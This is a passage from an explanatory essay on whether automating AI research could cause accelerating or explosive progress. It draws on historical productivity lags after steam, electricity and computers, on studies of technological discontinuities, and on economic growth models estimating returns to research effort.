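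Crops offer a rough comparison because a better corn plant doesn't speed up a breeder's work the way a faster chip speeds up a designer's. The same economists found that research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5 percent a year, slightly more slowly than for chips. If faster chips had greatly sped up chip design, one might expect the opposite. But the two fields differ in too many ways, including how much room they had for improvement, to put much weight on this.

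Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity may have fallen so quickly because research effort rose so quickly and used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, the decline depends on how much researchers have already found, and a faster search would reach the harder problems sooner.

### Engelbart's plan

Nobody planned these loops as a way to pull ahead of the rest of the world, but in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would use one for that purpose. UberTool picks a set of tools that can improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

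Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying something like this, though without any ambition to take over the world. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including the people who develop computer tools. In 1968 he and the skilled team he had assembled showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team used its own inventions while developing new ones. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

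Hanson doubted that a visit to the future would have helped Engelbart much. Engelbart already understood the main ideas but lacked the thousands of small insights that make a tool effective. These insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that the plan would have failed, but gave a different reason. In a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compared Engelbart's team to an optimising compiler run on its own source code. The compiler might make itself 50 percent faster, but only once, because "the changes don't increase its ability to make future changes".

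Yudkowsky argued that the gains in such a loop are smaller than they look. If Engelbart expects word processing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their work is struggling with the typewriter, the actual gain is 2 percent. The rest of their work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a word processor can't do for them. A small team also depends mostly on other people's progress. If it produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up the total by 0.5 percent.

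The remaining gain can shrink from one round to the next. Yudkowsky imagines a productivity boost of 50 percent that leads to another 10 percent and then 1 percent. Together these multiply productivity by 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.67. Productivity then stays at that level, so a chart of it would show a step.

One reader objected that Engelbart's plan had more or less succeeded. The internet, Google and the rest of modern computing extend what people can think and do, and engineers rely on them to build the next generation of chips. Yudkowsky answered that rapid growth by humanity as a whole is very different from one AI advancing faster than humanity.

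Hanson's evidence is about whether one team can pull far ahead of the others, but the reader was talking about whether the whole field speeds up. A field can speed up without any team pulling far ahead, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence against a field-wide speedup. His case also matches an AI company less closely, because an AI company develops the models its researchers use, although it usually depends on other companies for its chips.

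### Arguments that the feedback must fade

In the essay that Vinding quotes, Naam goes further and says that superhuman intelligence already exists, in organisations whose people work together using software and vast stores of knowledge. These organisations improve themselves, but their improvement hasn't become explosive. Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all growing more slowly in percentage terms than before, and Intel's growth had slowed too. But growth in revenue and staff depends on how many customers a company has left to win, so it is a poor measure of how quickly Intel's chips were improving. Moore's law held up while Intel's growth slowed.

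Vinding questions whether software engineers are the main bottleneck. He argues that even if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on software, hardware and energy would soon run short, and AI could then keep accelerating only if the whole economy did. This is a good reason to expect a limit to any burst of software progress, but the burst could still be abrupt. A large rise that was slowed by a chip shortage after a year would look like a jump.

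Naam also tried to show by arithmetic that self-improvement fades, in two posts that Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In the first, Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is 1.41, which is about 70 percent of 2.) But by the same rule, the team could only have built an AI as intelligent as the team, so it could not have built the one in the example.

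In a chart in his second post, Naam avoids the contradiction by assuming that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. If the difficulty of building an AI is proportional to its intelligence, each AI can build one twice as intelligent as itself. If the difficulty grows with the square of the new AI's intelligence, each AI can build one whose intelligence is twice the square root of its own.

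| Designer | Difficulty proportional to intelligence | Difficulty grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 |
| Fifth AI | 32 | 3.83 |

In the last column every AI is better than the one before, but the gain shrinks from 100 percent to 41, 19, 9 and 4 percent, and intelligence never gets past 4.

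The result depends entirely on the assumed difficulty, which Naam supports with analogies to computing the exact behaviour of molecules and finding the shortest route through many cities. Both are extremely hard. Gwern replies that people rarely need exact answers. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible length. An AI researcher similarly needs a better design, which may be far easier to find than the best one. Gwern also objects that the calculation holds each AI's computing power fixed, when a capable AI could get more.

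These objections defeat the claim that feedback has to fade, but it may still fade. The chip data are much stronger evidence than either analogy that research gets harder. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam also expected a long wait because hardly anyone had an incentive to work on powerful AI, but that is no longer true.

### Who did the inventing?

The science fiction author Ted Chiang also uses compilers as an analogy, in his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, by cowtrix, quotes one of his thought experiments, in which an AI program as capable as an average human programmer runs for a year on a computer made a hundred times faster. Chiang compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with a programming task. Extra speed doesn't necessarily bring extra ability,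 just as copy 2 of the self-compiling compiler is faster than copy 1 but no more capable.

cowtrix likes the compiler analogy, though he thinks Chiang somewhat misreads it, and argues that AI differs from a human mind in an important way. Developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power, even if nobody understands the network that results. A compiler gains nothing from a bigger computer except speed. cowtrix adds that self-improvement can proceed in tiny steps. Someone with an IQ of 300 may not be able to raise another person's to 350, but raising it to 301 seems easier, and fifty such steps cover the same distance. This works only if the next step always remains possible. For the compiler, it stops being possible at copy 3.

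The compiler stops improving because it never edits its own source code. People do that, and they also did most of the inventing in the other loops. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the old cases are a guide to AI. Yudkowsky made the same point about UberTool on Overcoming Bias, writing that it would be "a different story" if the tool were a mind that could take over a growing share of the intellectual work.

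The objection holds almost completely for compilers. Decades of slow gains show how quickly people found better rules, and an AI that writes the rules, as Google DeepMind's code-writing system AlphaEvolve does for some programs, might find them faster. But it couldn't do much to speed up a program that already runs close to the limit of what its hardware allows.

It matters less that machine tools couldn't produce ideas, because a lack of ideas wasn't what held back progress. Watt designed his engine in a day or two, then waited ten years for a cylinder. More inventors would have helped him little unless one of them could bore it. A French encyclopedia had illustrated the slide-rest, the sliding tool-holder that Maudslay made famous, by 1717, and Leonardo da Vinci had sketched many modern tools two centuries before that. Roe gives most of the credit to the people who first built such things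 well enough to be useful. If AI research depends more on running experiments than on thinking of them, automating the thinking could likewise do little to speed it up.

The objection applies least to chip design. Software took over much of the intellectual work long ago, including calculations that no person could do, and progress stayed steady. But people still did the rest, and the companies' research effort took 43 years to grow 18-fold.

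Copies of an AI researcher could multiply much faster than the number of human researchers has grown. In a simple model where growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers, an 18-fold jump in research effort in 1971 would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast at first. Growth would then have slowed as the easier ideas ran out. In practice, duplicated work and the time it takes to build factories would have kept the initial speedup well below 18-fold.

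## Did steam, electricity and computers show up as jumps in productivity?

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy also told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the figures for economic output and couldn't find them. He concluded that new technologies spread too slowly to cause a visible jump in output, and that the same will be true of AI. Economists who searched the record more thoroughly found productivity gains from steam, electricity and computers, but the gains came decades after the inventions.

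Most of this work uses labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour of work. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment produce more than before. The second reason is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to British productivity growth. He counted the gains from workers having more steam power to use and from each unit of it becoming cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved it about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of its output. Spread over 40 years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

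| Period | Factory and mine engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Crafts estimates that its main effect came about 80 years later. Compounded over the 150 years, the totals in the table amount to an increase of about 23 percent in output per worker. Crafts left out indirect gains, such as from factories clustering in cities, but he thinks most of these came after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but not earlier.

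The early engines were too expensive for most uses. A Newcomen engine, the type used before Watt's, burned 30 pounds of coal to do the work Watt's did with 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-1800s, but textile mills couldn't run them economically until the 1840s, when a better boiler became available. As late as 1830, Britain got no more power from steam than from water, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of its capital.

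### Electricity

Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet according to History News Network's summary of Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Around that time, steam still provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, such motors provided about 78 percent.

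David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, place the delayed gains in the 1920s. For about three decades before then, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster.

A steam-powered factory drove its machines through overhead shafts and belts. At first, manufacturers added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft for a whole group of machines. The large gains came when every machine got its own motor. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so builders could put a factory on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Manufacturers could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

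Factory owners waited to electrify because their old plants still worked, and replacing them didn't pay until electricity became much cheaper after 1914 and investment in new factories picked up in the 1920s. Labour had also become scarce because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and employers began to hire more selectively and keep their workers longer. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other, so electricity alone doesn't explain the rise in productivity.

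Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, but the surge was much weaker in the economy as a whole. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing and by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, across all private business.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, spreadsheets and databases were appearing in every workplace by then, with no apparent effect on productivity. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

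Later estimates make it less of a paradox. Crafts reproduces figures by the economists Oliner and Sichel, who estimated how much of American productivity growth came from making and using information technology.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

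Information technology was already providing half of all growth when Solow made his joke, and it was contributing more than steam ever did in Britain. It then accounted for all of the acceleration in growth in the late 1990s. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much so soon.

The boom didn't last. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, puts growth in output per hour at nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Nine years at the higher rate leave output per hour about 14 percent above where the lower rate would have taken it. Growth then returned to roughly its old pace, so computers produced a step in the level of productivity, spread over nine years.

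Karpathy is therefore wrong that computers can't be found in the figures, but he has a point about the long run. American productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, despite one new technology after another. Each technology may have mattered little, or growth might have slowed without them as the gains from older ones ran out. Oliner and Sichel's method can't show which is true, because it doesn't estimate how the economy would have grown without computers.

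### Why measured gains lag behind

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general purpose technologies because they have many uses and people keep building new inventions around them. Companies rarely get the full benefit by just replacing an old machine with a new one. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), the bank's president, Mary Daly, gives the example of lenders that use AI to check loan documents. This saves time and money but leaves the lending process unchanged, much as when a factory replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout.

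Reorganising also distorts the statistics. Statisticians count an office as output when a company pays staff to build it, but when the company pays staff to redesign its work around AI, statisticians usually count the wages as a cost and miss the more effective organisation that results. Syverson, who worked on the problem with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, calls the pattern this produces a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips below its true value and then rises above it.

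Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. In the second year, 10 of them stop production work to redesign the process, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops 10 percent, although the redesign is worth as much as the missing units. In the third year, everyone returns to production and the new process raises output to 110, so measured productivity jumps 22 percent. If the redesign had been counted as output, productivity would have stayed flat in the second year and risen 10 percent in the third.

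So the J-curve can hide a real gain at first and then make it look more sudden than it was. Syverson and his colleagues found that for other technologies the undercounting could last well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent. If companies adopt AI widely and measured productivity barely rises, AI may be doing little, or its gains may still be undercounted.

An AI that could take over an entire existing job would require less reorganisation than electric motors did, so the delay might be shorter. But the loan example suggests that companies have so far mostly used AI for separate tasks.

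### A change of regime with no starting date

Growth did speed up greatly around the Industrial Revolution, even though steam contributed so little at first, but the change took most of a century. In the estimates Crafts uses, Britain's total output grew 0.6 percent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73. An economy doubles in about 116 years at the first rate and about 29 at the last. Some of the increase came from a growing workforce, but TFP growth also rose, from zero to 0.3 and then 0.75 percent a year.

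Steam never contributed enough to explain Britain's new growth rate, which must have come from many improvements at once. Someone looking for the effect of a single technology in the growth figures can therefore miss a change in the overall rate. Patel's argument rests on such changes in the overall rate.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, and they had more ideas in turn. Kremer's model therefore predicts that the population's growth rate will be proportional to its size, and he found that population estimates for most of human history fit this prediction.

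If a population starts out growing 0.05 percent a year and follows this rule, it takes 1,000 years to double. The next doubling takes 500 years, and the one after that 250. If nothing intervened, the population would reach infinity after 2,000 years. In reality, the world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, as people in richer countries had fewer children. On Kremer's account, the Industrial Revolution could be part of one long acceleration rather than a break with the past. Some models of explosive growth from AI rely on the same feedback between ideas and the number of minds.

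Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This pattern is supporting evidence, but a handful of regions can't establish a law, and they differed in much besides population.

The main weakness is that population figures for most of Kremer's period are rough guesses, because hardly anyone counted people before modern times. A smooth curve through them may come in large part from how historians filled the gaps. Productivity estimates have changed substantially even for Britain, one of the best-documented economies of its time. Older estimates had TFP growth rising from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent in 1800–1830, then falling to 0.8 percent. Newer estimates show only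 a modest acceleration. World figures for 5000 BC are therefore too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in bursts.

### Jumps in individual technologies

National figures combine thousands of products, which could hide jumps in individual technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for such jumps. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures its size in years of extra progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

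AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, each a sudden jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many depended on a debatable reading of the earlier trend, so the group separately counted the clear ones of more than 100 years. Ten events produced these larger jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and what may have caused them. Nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor came from newly discovered physics, and nuclear weapons also had an enormous budget, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Other jumps came from odd projects that few people had a reason to attempt. One was the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Another was a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away. The rest are an Egyptian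 pyramid, a New York bridge, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.

The flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But planes couldn't fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships. Planes had become faster gradually over those sixteen years, but the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day because they had only just become able to fly that far.

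The size of a jump also depends on how it is measured. The telegraph cable of 1858, which worked for only about a month, put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

How large a jump looks also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead. But the navy's largest ships had been growing along an accelerating curve like Kremer's, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

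Even among these ten events, some mainly marked the start of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery, which brought both a sudden jump and faster growth afterward, at 5.7 degrees a year.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share it found, 12 in 38 or about a third, is a loose upper limit for technology in general. A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked at 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. Its author guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even four might be too many.

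Neither of the survey's two AI cases contained a ten-year jump. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that drew the whole field towards deep learning, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. A ten-year threshold is also too high for a field that moves this fast. If an AI company made three years of progress in a week, almost everyone would call it a jump, but it would fall below the survey's threshold.

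### AI in the figures for 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has sped up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 2.3 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but it was only 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier.

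AI probably didn't start the faster productivity trend, which Syverson dates to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. Workers were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. He thinks AI may be contributing by now. Industries that use more AI have sped up more on average, as one would expect if it were, but the relationship is weak enough to be chance. It more than doubles in strength if he leaves out retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, though he warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky.

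The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP). Heavy spending on data centres and software could explain the difference, since it gives workers more equipment without necessarily making the economy more efficient.

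The 1990s are a reason not to read too much into the lower figure. When the San Francisco Fed's economists gave the model only data up to 1997, it couldn't clearly identify the computer boom either. They used revised data, so the boom was even harder to detect at the time. Daly adds that the figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and that later revisions showed it had begun before 1995.

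Scientific output should be a more direct sign of faster research. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers posted online and found that the number about AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all. Much of the data ends in 2025, before the strongest current models were released. Brand also mentions that private laboratories may have had most of the gains, which public papers wouldn't reveal, but doubts this is the explanation.

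A jump inside those laboratories could easily go unnoticed in the national statistics. Suppose that AI research makes up 0.2 percent of the economy and doubles its output in a year with the same staff. Even if statisticians valued every new discovery in full, national productivity would rise by only 0.2 percent. The latest revision to the third-quarter figures made a bigger difference, raising the growth rate from 3.6 to 4.9 percent and so changing output per hour by about 0.3 percent. In practice, statisticians mostly value a company's own research by what it costs, so twice as many discoveries on the same budget would at first add nothing to measured productivity.

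The larger effect would come from other companies using the better AI. If a company adopts it two years after the jump and needs three more to reorganise its work, most of its gain will appear in the statistics in the fifth year. Other companies will adopt it earlier or later, so even an overnight jump in AI would add to national growth over many years.

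## How does the feedback loop work, and when does it speed itself up?

Economists describe AI research with a loop like the one in Kremer's model, with copies of an AI in place of people. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, which then find further improvements sooner. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that can do all software research. One copy writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples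 each time while the workforce only doubles.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two copies write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but in this one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

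### The growth equation

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or have to wait for each other. Economists call this stepping on toes. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier studies that found the effect to be fairly strong.

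The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles, so it halves when efficiency quadruples.

The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for instance, a workforce that grows 10 percent a year keeps efficiency growing by about 12 percent a year.

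The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β, which is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, and it matters because new software builds on old. In an example from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), 200 people working for a year put in twice as much effort as 100 people do in the same time.

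### When AI supplies the labour

If AI takes over all of the research, the workforce is L = C·A, where C is the number of chips and A is the efficiency of the software.

That workforce could equal about 20 million researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which allows for an error of ten times in either direction. The paper estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 20 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

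Replacing L with C·A in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If the number of chips stays the same, only A changes. When λ is larger than β, better software raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. When λ is smaller than β, better software lowers it. Saying that λ is larger than β is the same as saying that r is above 1.

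Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows three cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, which Eth and Davidson estimate is about the recent pace.

| | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 1 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 7% longer | 7% shorter | 29% shorter |
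| Second doubling | 6.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 6.9 months | 5.2 months | 3.0 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.9 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Efficiency after one year | 3.8 times | 4.2 times | 5.8 times |
| Time until efficiency has risen about a thousandfold | 7.0 years | 3.7 years | 19.8 months |
| Time until the model reaches infinity | Never | 7.5 years | 20.5 months |

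All three curves are smooth. Even with r at 2, efficiency never jumps, although it rises 68-fold in 18 months. The curves for r at 0.8 and r at 1.2 are only about 10 percent apart after a year, although the first is slowing down and the second is speeding up. Few measures of AI progress are accurate enough to tell them apart that early.

The equation must fail before the date when its values become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Any acceleration would then be the early part of an S-shaped curve, as it seems to have been for world population.

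Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1, because handing research to millions of AI workers would raise the pace at the start. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time could drop from six months to one or two. If it dropped to one month and r were 0.7, the first doubling would take a month and the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise 32-fold in ten months, and its growth would keep slowing after that. On a chart this would look more like a step than a bend, since the faster growth wouldn't last. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency in the model would become infinite after 81 days.

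Those examples set λ to 1, which leaves out duplicated effort. How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last if λ is 1, but only 7 percent less if λ is 0.6.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work, because the equation applies to human labour too. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

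The chip industry shows why r can be above 1 even though ideas get harder to find. In the figures of Bloom and colleagues, research effort grew by about 6.7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent, which makes r about 5. Progress didn't accelerate, because a better chip didn't add engineers the way that better software would add AI researchers. (The figure isn't directly comparable with r for software, since the industry's research spending also paid for equipment.)

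For software, Eth and Davidson rely most on a study of image recognition by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Erdil and his colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

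Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Including improvements made after the main training run might double r, and including new abilities, as well as cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. Applying these adjustments to a range of starting values gives them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips, which wouldn't happen in a software-only loop. They put the chance of accelerating progress under these conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

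The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so the conclusion depends more on judgement than on the image recognition data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill similarly put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 percent. They raise it to 75 percent if AI also improves chip technology, and to 90 percent if it builds the chips too, because the returns from the separate loops add up. However, each cycle of the chip loops takes longer than a cycle of the software loop.

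Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of r for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Again counting papers, they got central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The 90 percent range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill don't trust the paper counts much, because counting papers about language leaves out work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that heavily inspired the "residual connections" in language models. They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about 3-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research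 input and staff for one third, r is just below 1. This method leaves out research done outside OpenAI. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months.

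These estimates are not fully independent. Ho worked on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and several of the figures come from similar counts of papers. The historical data also mix the effects of better ideas and more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore have found less to improve, and their r would have been lower.

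### If research also needs chips

The condition for acceleration changes if researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI workers. Ho and Whitfill consider a version of the equation in which research input is one third labour and two thirds computing power for experiments. When only labour grows, its effect shrinks to a third, and so does r, which puts all of their estimates of r below 1. In the table's fastest case, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling would take 12 percent longer than the last instead of 29 percent less time.

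In that version, extra labour can still partly make up for a lack of chips. If experiments are indispensable and their number can't grow, progress won't keep accelerating, whatever the value of r.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their equation gave conflicting results. Chan and colleagues interpret this evidence to mean that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do.

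Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But efficiency gains won't allow more experiments if the leading models grow just as fast and the experiments have to grow with them.

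### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord accepts that AI research could accelerate, but argues that the usual equation makes an infinite value look too easy to reach. His paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, instead of for λ/β. In the three cases in the table, his r is 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, where λ/β is 0.8, 1.2 and 2. Both cross 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values aren't interchangeable.

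In the usual equation, growth is exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this results from using a power of A. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, efficiency might square every six months, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

To find out whether a curve reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time needed for each small gain. The total is finite only if the gains speed up quickly enough. He thinks the logarithm could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew, perhaps because they shared results. He admits that even a little duplicated effort could prevent this, so the possibility is narrow in a continuous equation. It becomes much more likely once the equation includes the time the loop takes.

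### The time each round takes

In Jones's equation, every improvement helps researchers immediately, though in practice they have to wait for each new model. Ord calls the time one round of the loop takes the "generation time".

He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most listeners to notice. A continuous equation describes that rise well enough, but rounds of AI research can last months, so their steps matter.

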